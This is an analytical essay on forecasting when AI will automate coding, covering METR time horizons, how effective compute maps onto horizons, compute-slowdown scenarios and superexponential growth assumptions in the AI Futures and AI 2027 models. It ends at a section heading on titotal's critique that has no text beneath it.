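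The AI can write its own tests and then work for a very long time to pass them. It still makes bad decisions, but the tests expose many of them and it can try again. Because such tasks are easy to check, the developer can also train the AI on them more easily.

Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he thought would take people three to 30 person-years each. The AI completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. In one project, the result came close to or beat a substantial commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. The code quality was low in both projects. He had spent an hour or two writing guidance and sometimes had to remind the AI of its priorities or tell it to keep going.

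Greenblatt expected the 90% horizon on the same kind of task to be only hours or days at the end of 2026. If the 50% horizon is two work-years, or 4,000 hours, and the 90% horizon is 16 hours, then $\beta$ on METR's S-shaped curve is about 0.4 and the 80% horizon is about 120 hours, or three working weeks. An AI could therefore finish half of two-year projects of this kind and still fall short of a required one-month horizon at 80% reliability.

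Most AI research isn't easily checked software work. Building internal tools and writing a fast version of a precisely specified experiment come close, but checking a change to a full-scale training run takes expensive experiments, and much other research needs judgement about what to try and what the results mean. When Greenblatt gave his system a hard AI research task, it made about as much progress as a strong professional would in between a few days and a little over a week. It was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and it wasted time waiting for runs to finish. He expects great strength on easily checked software to speed up research moderately, after which companies would quickly run into another bottleneck.

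These results make it harder to choose a single required horizon, because the same AI has very different horizons on different parts of the job. According to Greenblatt, the most important factor is whether the AI can check its own work as it goes. Many tasks that METR can score afterwards do not allow this, so an AI could have a horizon of years on software it can check itself and 27 hours on METR's tasks.

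### Projects longer than a career

A requirement of 125 years seems absurd if one pictures a single programmer. One reader of the AI Futures Project argued for a natural ceiling of ten years, which is how much software engineering an engineer does in a 40-year career if it takes up a quarter of their time. On this view, no individual could do a longer task, so an AI with 80% reliability on ten-year tasks is already superhuman.

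But companies assign their largest projects to teams. Fifty people working on one system for two and a half years put in 125 person-years, so a requirement of 125 years is quite ordinary if it measures the total labour in such a project. The requirement might be two or three years if it measures how long one person would need for the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. Lifland attributes part of his disagreement with Kokotajlo to this difference in counting, and part to Kokotajlo's view that a lower success rate would be enough.

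The shorter count fits METR's idea of a horizon better, since METR means serial labour and excludes work that people could simply divide up. Large software projects can be only partly divided, because their parts depend on each other and someone has to keep the whole design in mind. According to a summary posted by a reader, Cotra doubts that AI managers could fully succeed in splitting huge projects among AI workers, since dividing up a complex project is a massive job in itself. But she thinks AI's patience and ability to produce documentation easily might make the approach surprisingly effective.

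METR warns that its tasks are all self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves collaboration. An AI with a three-year horizon on such tasks might be able to replace an employee on a three-year project with the usual guidance from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole project alone. METR's data cannot distinguish these cases because none of its tasks involve a continuing exchange with a person.

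In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a critic objected to the 125-year time horizon requirement, and Kokotajlo agreed that it is "complete overkill" for automating enough coding that experiments and research taste become the bottleneck. He may well be right, but automating that much coding is a lower bar than replacing every human coder. Another commenter defended the requirement as an allowance for tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that a staff builds up. METR's tasks do omit this knowledge, but a 125-year horizon is a very indirect way to measure it.

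Kokotajlo also argues that an AI may never need the longest horizon if it improves fast enough, because the company would keep replacing it with better versions whose horizons stay ahead of the work. Lifland calls the required rate of improvement "escape velocity" and says he does not fully understand the argument.

Suppose an AI with a one-year horizon starts a project that would take people four years. If it works five times as fast as people, the project lasts nearly ten months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the company's newest AI will by then have a horizon of more than six years. But if the AI works 30 times as fast, it finishes in seven weeks, when the horizon has grown by only about a third. The argument therefore works better for slow AI than for the very fast agents in the definition of a superhuman coder. It also assumes that later versions can repair bad decisions made early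 on. The formal test for an automated coder puts one fixed AI into a present-day company, so future upgrades don't help it qualify, though they could let a company manage without human coders before an AI passes the test.

### Whether any finite horizon is enough

The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to the automated coder, partly because of what a horizon means. Kokotajlo finds it natural to read a one-year horizon as meaning that a company should hire a person for coding tasks that take much longer than a year and use the AI for tasks that take much less. On this reading, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon.

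An automated coder doesn't need an unlimited time horizon, since no company has coding tasks of unlimited length. But the horizon might pass through the relevant range so abruptly that no particular value is informative. The AI Futures Project points out that human skill doesn't seem to depend much on task length, since coders who can write short programs can also write long ones. If AI systems come to resemble people in this respect, a general ability to plan and correct mistakes will let them replace coders without first stalling at a particular task length.

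METR's own measure is more compatible with a finite horizon because it counts how often an AI succeeds, not whether it does better than a person. Lifland and Jurkovic note that people also succeed less often on longer tasks, so even an AI that beats everyone could have a finite horizon. A physicist who commented on the December 2025 model called an infinite horizon incoherent for any finite system, arguing that chess engines are far better than people but still can't solve infinitely long puzzles. Another reader replied that an infinite horizon just means being able to do things that people could not do in any amount of time, much as people can do things that field mice can't.

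The physicist preferred steady exponential growth and suspected that an 80% time horizon of one month might be enough for a superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project considered it reasonable to combine steady growth with a lower requirement. Kokotajlo wrote that if he switched to an exponential trend, he would have to reconsider the required horizon, because he would be interpreting horizons differently. Forecasters therefore can't choose the target and the growth curve independently. A 100-year requirement makes most sense for someone who expects the last doublings to come very quickly, while someone who expects every doubling to take 3.6 months has reason to choose a much shorter horizon.

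## Converting compute into time horizons

The dates in the last section assume that time horizons keep doubling on a fixed schedule. That is reasonable only while companies keep adding compute and improving their methods at today's pace. To estimate the effect of a change in pace, a forecaster has to relate time horizons to effective compute.

### A straight line on two logarithmic scales

The usual connection is a power law, which is a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales:

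$$\ln H = a + \gamma \ln E, \qquad E = C \times S$$

$H$ is the time horizon, $E$ is effective compute, $C$ is training compute and $S$ is software efficiency. The slope $\gamma$ determines how much the horizon grows as effective compute grows. If $\gamma$ is 1, doubling effective compute doubles the horizon.

Forecasters usually fit the slope from growth rates. If $g$ stands for the number of doublings per year, the straight line implies

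$$g_H = \gamma\,(g_C + g_S)$$

Kwa's near-term annual growth rates are 2.6-fold for compute (1.38 doublings) and 5-fold for software (2.32 doublings). Effective compute therefore doubles 3.70 times a year. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months doubles 3.33 times a year, so $\gamma$ is 3.33/3.70, or 0.90. Each tenfold rise in effective compute then multiplies the horizon by about eight.

With this slope, a forecaster can convert a required horizon into a required amount of effective compute. Raising the horizon from 27 hours to one work-year takes about 120 times the effective compute of the current best model. Reaching Lifland's requirement of 125 work-years takes about 25,000 times the effective compute of that same model.

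These multiples depend on the assumed rate of software progress, but the dates do not, as long as compute and software keep growing in their present proportions. If software efficiency grows only 3.5-fold a year, the fitted slope rises to 1.05 and the work-year needs only about 60 times as much effective compute. But effective compute also grows more slowly, so the model still reaches a work-year in 22 months. Errors in the slope and in the growth rate of effective compute stop cancelling when those proportions change, which is when forecasters want to use the mapping.

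### Why past data cannot separate compute from software

From 2019 to 2025, training compute, software efficiency and the time horizon all grew at fairly steady rates, so each is roughly a straight line against time on a logarithmic chart. Such data are equally consistent with slow software progress and a horizon that rises steeply with effective compute, or with fast software progress and a horizon that rises less steeply. More years of the same steady growth would not distinguish between the two.

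One way to isolate the effect of compute is to compare models that a developer trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), does this for three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, the capability score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Any yearly improvement in the best models beyond what their added compute predicts is due to software.

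The central estimate is that software efficiency grows about 6-fold a year. But the three model families give separate estimates of 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold, and the full range runs from no progress to 50-fold a year. The estimates vary because if compute improved the models in a family only a little, more of the later progress has to be attributed to software.

The same paper links the capability score to METR's measurements. The logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the score, and a line fitted to about 60% of the models explained 85% of the variation among the rest. Multiplying the two slopes gives $\gamma$ without an assumption about software growth. The result averages 0.62 and ranges from 0.44 to 0.74 across model families. Whitfill and colleagues used a similar method on Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and got 0.45, close to the 0.44 that the benchmark data give for Llama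 3.1.

All of these slopes are below the 0.90 fitted from current growth rates. A 3.6-month doubling time requires software efficiency to grow about 16-fold a year if the true slope is 0.62, and about 60-fold if it is 0.45. Ordinary improvements in methods are unlikely to produce such rates, but "software" here covers everything that lengthens the horizon without adding to measured training compute, including better data and the recent expansion of reinforcement learning. The model families are also old and were far less capable than today's best systems, so their slope may no longer apply.

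According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), steady increases in compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms. The paper estimates how much compute individual innovations save at different scales, and finds that some save more on large training runs than on small ones. A company that trains bigger models therefore gets more software progress from ideas it already has. If it stopped scaling up, part of its apparent software progress would stop too.

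### Why horizon growth might be proportional to compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reach a similar conclusion from a simple theoretical model in which more compute allows both larger training runs and more of the experiments that improve the methods.

They start by assuming only that the horizon is some smooth function of effective compute. The growth equation above then holds at every moment, although $\gamma$ could change as systems improve. For software they use Jones's equation, with experiment compute $X$ as the only research input:

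$$\frac{dS}{dt} \propto S^{1-\beta} X^{\lambda} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{growth rate of } S \;\propto\; \frac{X^{\lambda}}{S^{\beta}}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the return to more experiments, and $\beta$ is again the rate at which improvements get harder to find.

The fraction on the right corrects itself. If software improves very fast, the denominator outgrows the numerator and progress slows. If software improves too slowly, the numerator pulls ahead and progress picks up. Growth settles where the two keep pace:

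$$g_S = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_X$$

So in the long run, software can grow only as fast as experiment compute allows. The next assumption is that companies divide their research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. Then $g_C$ and $g_X$ both equal the growth rate of total research compute, $g$, and the horizon grows at

$$g_H = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

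In the 2019–2025 data, $g_H$ and $g$ were both roughly constant. If $\lambda/\beta$ is constant too, $\gamma$ must also have been constant, which makes the mapping a power law. The coefficient on $g$ is then constant, so horizon growth is proportional to compute growth.

The model families offer a partial check on the power law, which should give every family a straight line with the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to 30 data points, and it explained 91% of the variation within the families. The points levelled off at the top, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest ones with too little data for their size. Correcting for this raised the explained variation to 95%, but a curve that flattens still fitted slightly better than a straight line. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive, as it covers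 only two families and about four orders of magnitude in compute.

Adding human researchers to the equation changes the result little. With estimates for OpenAI, whose staff grew 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

A bigger problem is that the derivation assumes steady growth in both compute and the time horizon, but the horizon's growth has sped up. Its doubling time has fallen from seven months to 3.6. If the two growth rates were strictly proportional, compute growth should have risen from, say, 4-fold a year to about 15-fold. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of frontier training compute at a steady 5-fold a year since 2020. Over part of that period, progress on the ECI also sped up. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024,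 compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Something other than the total quantity of compute sped up progress, and the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth has evidently changed. A slowdown in compute could still slow the horizon's growth.

### The delays in the slowdown scenario

To estimate how much a slowdown might matter, the same researchers used OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030. The forecast roughly follows the historical trend until about 2028, and then growth slows. They assumed that spending would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep increasing as before.

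In this scenario, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, the date the plain trend suggests, and the 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than the trend suggests. The 80% horizon is delayed more because it starts shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after 2028, when compute grows more slowly. For the same reason, reaching a longer horizon is delayed more than reaching a shorter one, so the delay would be especially long if full coding automation needs a horizon of decades.

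The flattening curve lengthens the delays, because each further step in the horizon takes more compute than the one before. With that curve, the slowdown delays a 50% horizon of one week by seven years instead of two.

The individual dates are already outdated because they assume that horizons double every seven months. At that rate, horizons would have grown from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in early 2025 to 27 hours around the beginning of 2028. METR reported a 27-hour horizon in November 2026, though on different tasks. If horizons keep growing this fast, they will already be longer than one month when the slowdown in OpenAI's forecast begins, and the scenario's delays will apply to much longer horizons.

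### If software progress can sustain itself

The derivation depends on leaving labour out of the software equation. If experiment compute is the only input, a million AI researchers make no more progress than a hundred, and software progress fades at a company whose compute stops growing. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI speeds up software progress without additional compute. They chose the assumption partly because it is plausible and partly because it simplifies the mathematics, and they offer the forecast only for the period before any such singularity begins.

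In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), a researcher at the think tank GovAI, starts from nearly the opposite assumption. His model fixes the number of chips and human researchers while AI does a growing share of the research. Progress accelerates by itself only if the share of research tasks AI can do and the research work done per chip both grow fast enough. If AI can't take on more tasks, the ones left to humans limit overall progress. Each chip must also do more work because automating more tasks otherwise just divides the same chips among more tasks.

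He estimates how many times each quantity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A value above 1 means that each round of progress adds more than enough research capacity for the next. The estimate for the range of tasks, which he derives partly from METR's horizon trend, is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). For work per chip, it is 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both values have to exceed 1, and they do in 49% of his simulations.

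The even odds mostly reflect uncertainty about how fast software efficiency grows. Progress becomes self-sustaining in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Estimates of this growth from the Llama families range from 1-fold to 50-fold a year.

Tadepalli's model uses compute to run the AI researchers but has no separate need for compute to test their ideas. He says it therefore can't be used to determine whether a shortage of experiment compute would prevent the acceleration. The proportionality result rests entirely on that shortage, and the model behind it leaves out AI labour. The 49% is therefore not the probability that Whitfill and colleagues' assumption is false. Tadepalli does show that the labour side gives no strong reason to rule out self-sustaining progress, so the case for proportionality has to rest on the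 shortage being severe.

### The AI Futures Model and its training runs

In the AI Futures Model, software progress depends on both labour and experiment compute, so a compute slowdown reduces it less than proportionally. When the AI Futures Project built the model in 2025, it lowered its projections for the leading company's compute and staff. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, that change alone delayed the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by about a year compared with the AI 2027 forecast.

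The horizon-based version of the model sets the slope from the current doubling time and the current growth rate of effective compute, though by default it lets the line steepen. The required horizon then determines how much effective compute is needed for an automated coder, and the rest of the model calculates when a company will have that much.

Since August 2026, the project's website has shown progress as an ECI score by default. The model treats the ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, and sets the line using a score of 161 and growth of 15 points a year, both from that time. At Kwa's rates, every tenfold increase in effective compute would add between 13 and 14 points. The linear relationship fits with the benchmark paper, in which the logarithm of the horizon also rises linearly with the capability score.

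The ECI also makes explicit that effective compute depends on how capability is measured, which the term tends to hide. We can say that new methods reach the same capability with a fifth of the compute only if we can tell that the capability is the same. If a software improvement helps a lot with programming but hardly at all with images, the value of $S$ depends on the benchmark. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and also increasingly doubts that a single number for training compute can determine what a system can do.

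In the same update, the group changed how software improvements take effect. In the old version effective compute was simply $C \times S$, with $C$ as all the training compute accumulated so far. A better algorithm therefore raised the value of every operation the company had ever spent on training, including operations from years before anyone had thought of the algorithm. In the new version, effective compute builds up as the company trains:

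$$\frac{dE}{dt} = T \times S$$

Here $T$ is the rate at which the company uses compute for training. An improvement in $S$ increases the value only of training done after it.

Suppose researchers double software efficiency overnight while effective compute is growing 13-fold a year. In the old version, effective compute also doubles overnight, but in the new version the company must first train for more than two months at the higher efficiency. The two versions give the same growth rate when everything grows steadily, so the change matters mainly when AI researchers start to find improvements very quickly, because training then limits how fast the company can use them. The AI Futures Project found that the change made very fast takeoffs less likely.

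The choice of equation also matters when a company suddenly loses compute. If it loses nine-tenths of its compute, the old formula can be applied in two ways, and neither works well. Cutting $C$ tenfold makes the company's best model instantly worse, although the company still has it. Leaving $C$ unchanged lets new algorithms keep upgrading all the past training, so progress slows by only about half, or less. With the new equation, progress at first falls to a tenth of its previous rate and then partly recovers. In simulations, it is about six times slower than if compute had merely stopped growing, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the cut comes two years before the automated coder, the median slowdown is about fivefold. In this respect the AI Futures Model is closer to Whitfill and colleagues than to a model in which software progress continues regardless of compute.

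### Evidence that compute growth will slow

The leading companies' compute has grown faster than the world's, which can continue only until they are using most of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute about quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the operational total at the end of that year. If they started at 20% and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

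From then on their growth would depend on the chip industry. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. There are some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant. To keep quadrupling beyond that point, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from around $1 trillion in 2027. That seems possible only if AI first makes the whole economy grow much faster.

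Training compute has also grown because training runs have become longer, but this source of growth will end. Companies have made their runs about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer runs. Runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods. On the current trend, runs would reach nine months around 2027. If they then stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, unless companies compensated by using more chips at once.

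Construction times could also slow compute growth. A company can rent a few thousand chips within days, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning and use. Investors want to see returns from one step before they pay for the next, so a longer wait at one step delays the next. By this estimate, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the trend would have predicted.

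So far there is little sign of that slowdown at the leading companies. In the 2025 estimate, OpenAI's compute stock grew about 2.2-fold a year in dollar terms. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing 3-fold a year at OpenAI and 4-fold at Anthropic. Part of the extra spending reflects higher prices, since the hourly cost of renting a chip had risen by about 30% by May. But the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has also doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown a little over 3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI.

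Financing may limit compute growth before construction does. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to fund part of it from other sources. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers.

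There is good evidence that compute growth of 4-fold or 5-fold a year will end within several years, but much weaker evidence that it will fall below 2-fold. AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, and by about 30% a year over a longer period. Even if the industry's spending stopped growing, its stock of compute would therefore still tend towards growth of 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year.

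### One slowdown, worked both ways

In METR's note on Kwa's simpler model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and 2-fold in 2030, after which growth slows gradually to 1.25-fold a year in 2058. An immediate drop to 1.25-fold a year would be a severe case, slightly worse than an end to all growth in spending.

If software efficiency keeps growing 5-fold a year, it still contributes 2.32 doublings a year. Compute now contributes 0.32 instead of 1.38, so the total is 2.64. Multiplying by the slope of 0.90 gives 2.38 doublings of the horizon per year, or one every 5.0 months.

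If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, both growth rates change by the same factor. That factor is 0.32/1.38, so the horizon grows at 23% of its former rate and its doubling time rises from 3.6 months to 15.4. Software efficiency would then grow only about 1.5-fold a year.

The table applies the same calculation to milder slowdowns, and to a complete halt in compute growth.

| Annual growth in compute | Doubling time if software growth is unaffected | Doubling time if horizon growth is proportional to compute growth |
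|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold (now) | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 2-fold | 4.0 months | 5.0 months |
| 1.5-fold | 4.6 months | 8.5 months |
| 1.25-fold | 5.0 months | 15.4 months |
| None | 5.7 months | Growth fades out |

If growth drops to 2-fold, as Kwa expects for 2030, the two assumptions differ by only a month. In the severe case they differ by a factor of three, and the time horizon would take 31 months to grow from 27 hours to one work-year if software is unaffected, but eight years if growth is proportional.

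The slope matters far less here. With a slope of 0.45, the value from the model families, and software growth raised to match the present trend, the first calculation gives 4.2 months instead of 5.0. Forecasts of what a compute slowdown would do are therefore less sensitive to the exact mapping from compute to horizons than to whether software progress depends on compute.

The proportional figure also describes long-run growth, which takes a long time to reach after a severe slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues could ignore the transition because it lasts only months while compute is growing fast. When compute grows by just 25% a year, the self-correcting fraction in the software equation changes slowly. If doubling experiment compute doubles the research input, so that $\lambda$ is 1, and $\beta$ is chosen to match today's rates, the doubling time is about 5 months just after the cut, nearly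 8 months after one year, just under 10 after two years and about 13 after five. The horizon then reaches one work-year after just under five years, about halfway between the two simple answers.

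## Assuming that each doubling comes faster than the last

A slowdown in compute growth would make each doubling of the time horizon take longer than the one before. The AI Futures Project, however, thinks that doublings get easier as horizons get longer. Each doubling would then take less time than the last, making growth superexponential.

### Why doublings might speed up

In the growth equation from the last section, $g_H = \gamma\,(g_C + g_S)$, the horizon's growth rate $g_H$ rises if the slope $\gamma$ rises, if training compute grows faster, or if software efficiency grows faster.

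A rising slope means that the same proportional increase in effective compute multiplies a longer horizon by a larger factor. For example, a tenfold increase in effective compute might multiply a one-hour horizon by eight but a one-year horizon by 30. Companies would not have to do anything differently for this to happen.

Effective compute could also grow faster while the mapping stays the same, because companies buy chips or hire researchers at a faster rate than before. This acceleration can't last long, since no company can keep raising the growth rate of its spending.

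AI that speeds up research makes effective compute grow faster too, but this acceleration can feed itself.

Forecasters usually reserve "superexponential" for the steeper mapping. Lifland explained in his AXRP interview that he plots the horizon against the logarithm of effective compute rather than the date, so that he can account separately for changes in spending and AI's help with research. A horizon can therefore grow exponentially in his sense and still curve upwards on METR's chart.

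### What shrinking doublings do to the dates

Suppose that effective compute grows at a constant rate, that the first doubling takes $D$ months, and that each later doubling takes a fraction $r$ of the time of the one before. The time needed for $n$ doublings is

$$T_n = D + Dr + Dr^2 + \dots + Dr^{\,n-1} = D\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

If $r$ is below 1, $r^n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and the total time approaches $D/(1-r)$. With $D = 3.6$ months and $r = 0.9$, the limit is 36 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite at the end of it.

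The horizon at time $t$ is

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{(1-r)\,t}{D}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln r}$$

With $r = 0.9$, the exponent is about −6.6, so the horizon grows about 96-fold each time the remaining time halves. Most of the growth therefore comes near the end.

The table starts from METR's 27-hour horizon of November 2026 and an initial doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Each doubling's length relative to the last ($r$) | Months to 2,000 hours (one work-year) | Months to 200,000 hours (100 work-years) | Months to an infinite horizon |
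|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 22 | 46 | Never |
| 0.99 | 22 | 44 | 360 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 35 | 72 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 27 | 36 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 17 | 18 |

An $r$ of 0.99 is technically superexponential but barely changes the dates. With an $r$ of 0.9, the time horizon reaches one work-year five months earlier than under exponential growth, and it reaches 100 work-years 19 months earlier.

Strong superexponential growth also makes the required horizon matter less. Raising the requirement from one work-year to 100 delays the forecast date by 24 months under exponential growth, nine months if $r$ is 0.9 and about four months if $r$ is 0.8. A forecaster who is confident that $r$ is low therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of the required horizon, but the forecast then depends heavily on $r$.

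Each doubling can come faster than the last without the horizon ever becoming infinite. For example, if the horizon follows $H_0 \times 2^{at + bt^2}$, with $a$ and $b$ positive, the doubling time keeps shrinking but the horizon is finite on every date. Evidence that growth is speeding up is therefore not evidence that the horizon will become infinite at a fixed date, although the version with a constant $r$ assumes both.

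In the AI Futures Model, each doubling of the time horizon needs a smaller increase in effective compute than the last, so the time it takes depends on how fast effective compute grows. At Kwa's growth rates, a doubling that takes 3.6 months uses about a 2.2-fold increase. If each doubling needs 10% fewer orders of magnitude than the last, the horizon becomes infinite at about 2,200 times today's effective compute, whereas the power law in the last section needed 25,000 times for a horizon of 125 years. Reaching an infinite horizon would take 36 months at Kwa's growth rates, or 72 months if effective compute grew half as fast.

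### The argument from an infinite horizon

The AI Futures Project's main argument is that AI will eventually outperform people at coding tasks of every length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches. If such an AI will exist after some finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially before then. Kwa and colleagues made a similar argument in the paper that introduced the measure.

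The premise that AI will eventually code better than humans is the easiest to accept. It requires only that human coders are well short of the best possible coding ability and that AI development continues.

It is less certain that superiority implies an infinite horizon, because METR bases an AI's horizon on how often it succeeds, but bases a task's length on how long it took the people who succeeded. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, gave an example. Suppose that only one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, and that this person needs an hour. An AI that succeeds at 30% of such tasks is far better at them than almost everyone, yet its 50% horizon on them is less than an hour.

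Lifland avoids this problem by changing the definition. In his version, the person timed is someone who typically does that kind of work at an AI company, and he assumes that this person always finishes eventually. The AI also has to be at least as efficient as the person. He supports the infinite horizon with a thought experiment in which a company's own coders work 100 times as fast, so they could attempt any task 100 times in the time allowed for one. If each attempt had at least a 2% chance of success and they could recognise a success, they would succeed more than 80% of the time on tasks of any length. If they worked a million times as fast, a chance of about two in a million per attempt would be enough.

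The thought experiment works only if the chance of success on one attempt doesn't keep falling towards zero as tasks get longer. The coders must also be able to tell when they have succeeded, which is much easier for software with good tests than for open-ended research.

The physicist who called an infinite horizon incoherent, in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, also considers superexponential curves in general "unphysical". This is a reasonable warning about quantities such as energy or the number of chips, but a horizon can become infinite without anything physical becoming infinite. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake in every hour's worth of work and fails if it leaves any uncorrected. Its 50% horizon is about seven hours if it corrects 90% of its mistakes, about 69 hours if it corrects 99%, and infinite if it corrects all of them.

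The same example shows why exponential growth could continue indefinitely. If every tenfold increase in effective compute removes nine-tenths of the remaining uncorrected mistakes, the horizon grows tenfold each time but never becomes infinite. The disagreement is about whether the failure rate on long tasks eventually reaches zero, or at least stops rising with task length, or instead keeps shrinking without doing either.

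Kwa faced a similar choice in his own model. He writes in his METR note that the fraction of research AI can do in that model approaches 100% without reaching it. In the AI Futures Model, the corresponding coding curve levels off at 105% by default, so AI can fully automate coding at a finite level of capability. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary.

Even if the horizon does become infinite one day, its growth could stay close to exponential until long after AI has replaced human coders. Lifland considers this possible but thinks a gradual departure from exponential growth is more likely than a sudden one. He expects AI systems to improve most on the longest tasks, which would flatten METR's S-shaped curve of success against task length before it eventually stays above 50% or 80% at every length.

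METR can check this prediction because a flatter curve puts the 80% horizon further below the 50% horizon. When the steepness $\beta$ is 0.86, the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, as it usually has been. If $\beta$ fell to 0.4, it would be 32 times shorter. Lifland said in the interview that the curve did not seem to be flattening yet.

### Whether long tasks need new skills

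Lifland's other argument could explain why the curve would steepen well before the time horizon becomes infinite. He divides the skills that a task requires into specialised knowledge and what he calls long-horizon agency: making plans, breaking down problems, choosing promising directions, and noticing and correcting mistakes. An AI mostly has to learn many unrelated facts and techniques to go from one-minute to five-minute tasks, but it mostly has to get slightly better at planning and correcting mistakes to go from 100-year to 500-year projects. Improving those skills helps with many tasks, and with many steps of each task.

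The idea is plausible but hard to quantify. A working month (167 hours) is 4.4 doublings longer than a working day (8 hours), so an $r$ of 0.9 implies that going from one month to two takes 63% as much progress as going from one day to two. Lifland has no measurement to support such a figure, and he told AXRP that he has had trouble stating the argument in a formally sound way.

Longer tasks may also be harder for AI than the argument suggests. Lifland and Jurkovic noted in 2025 that AI systems had so far relied more on knowledge, and less on general reasoning, than people do, so people's advantage on long tasks might not carry over to AI. They also noted that each step up in length might require a lot of training on tasks of that length, which could slow the doublings. Companies have far fewer examples of year-long projects than of hour-long ones, and training on a longer task takes more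 compute per attempt.

Some skills may matter only on long tasks, such as learning over the course of a year-long project. In the AI Futures Project's announcement of its December 2025 model, Kokotajlo wrote that continual learning and data efficiency seemed to him the two most plausible limitations of current AI, although he was not sure that AI needs either one to speed up research dramatically. If AI needs a new method for continual learning, progress might stall at some horizon and then jump, rather than accelerate smoothly.

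Lifland's intuition is that the speed-up becomes substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. Models had only just passed half a working week on METR's tasks in November 2026, so on this view there is little evidence yet about the part of the curve where the effect should be strongest.

### The AI 2027 horizon-extension method

The April 2025 forecast that accompanied AI 2027 turned these ideas into a simulation. The simulation was one of two methods that Lifland and Jurkovic used. Lifland put more weight on the other, which estimated how long AI would take to overcome each of several obstacles to real-world coding.

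Each simulation in the horizon-extension method starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15-minute horizon and extends it using a randomly drawn required horizon and initial doubling time. The doubling time has a median of 4.5 months and an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. The simulation then picks one of three growth curves. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to subexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% more. Jurkovic gave the three curves 50%, 40% and 10%, respectively.

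The simulation adds a median of four months for the AI to become as fast and cheap as the superhuman coder milestone requires. It subtracts about one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release. Finally, it shortens the whole period to account for AI speeding up research along the way.

Lifland's median requirement of ten work-years is 16.3 doublings above 15 minutes. These take 73 months at a constant 4.5 months each, but 37 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. After the adjustments for speed, cost and internal models, but without counting any help from AI, the superhuman coder would arrive around August 2031 under exponential growth and around August 2028 under superexponential growth.

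With AI's help included, the model's median settings gave September 2028 on the exponential curve and January 2027 on the superexponential one, according to the AI Futures Project. The choice of curve therefore moved the date by 20 months. AI's help had a similar or larger effect, moving the date by about 35 months on the exponential curve and about 19 on the superexponential one.

Lifland and Jurkovic both got a median in 2027 across all the simulations, although Lifland's typical required horizon was about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. The steep curve is part of the reason this disagreement made little difference to the medians.

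Lifland and Jurkovic supported the superexponential curve partly with METR's finding that horizons had doubled every 3.5 months in 2024–2025, compared with every seven months over the whole period. They also gave the argument that long tasks need few new skills. In a footnote, they mentioned the argument from infinite horizons but said it was unclear how much that argument supported faster growth at the horizons they were forecasting.

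### titotal's critique and the reply

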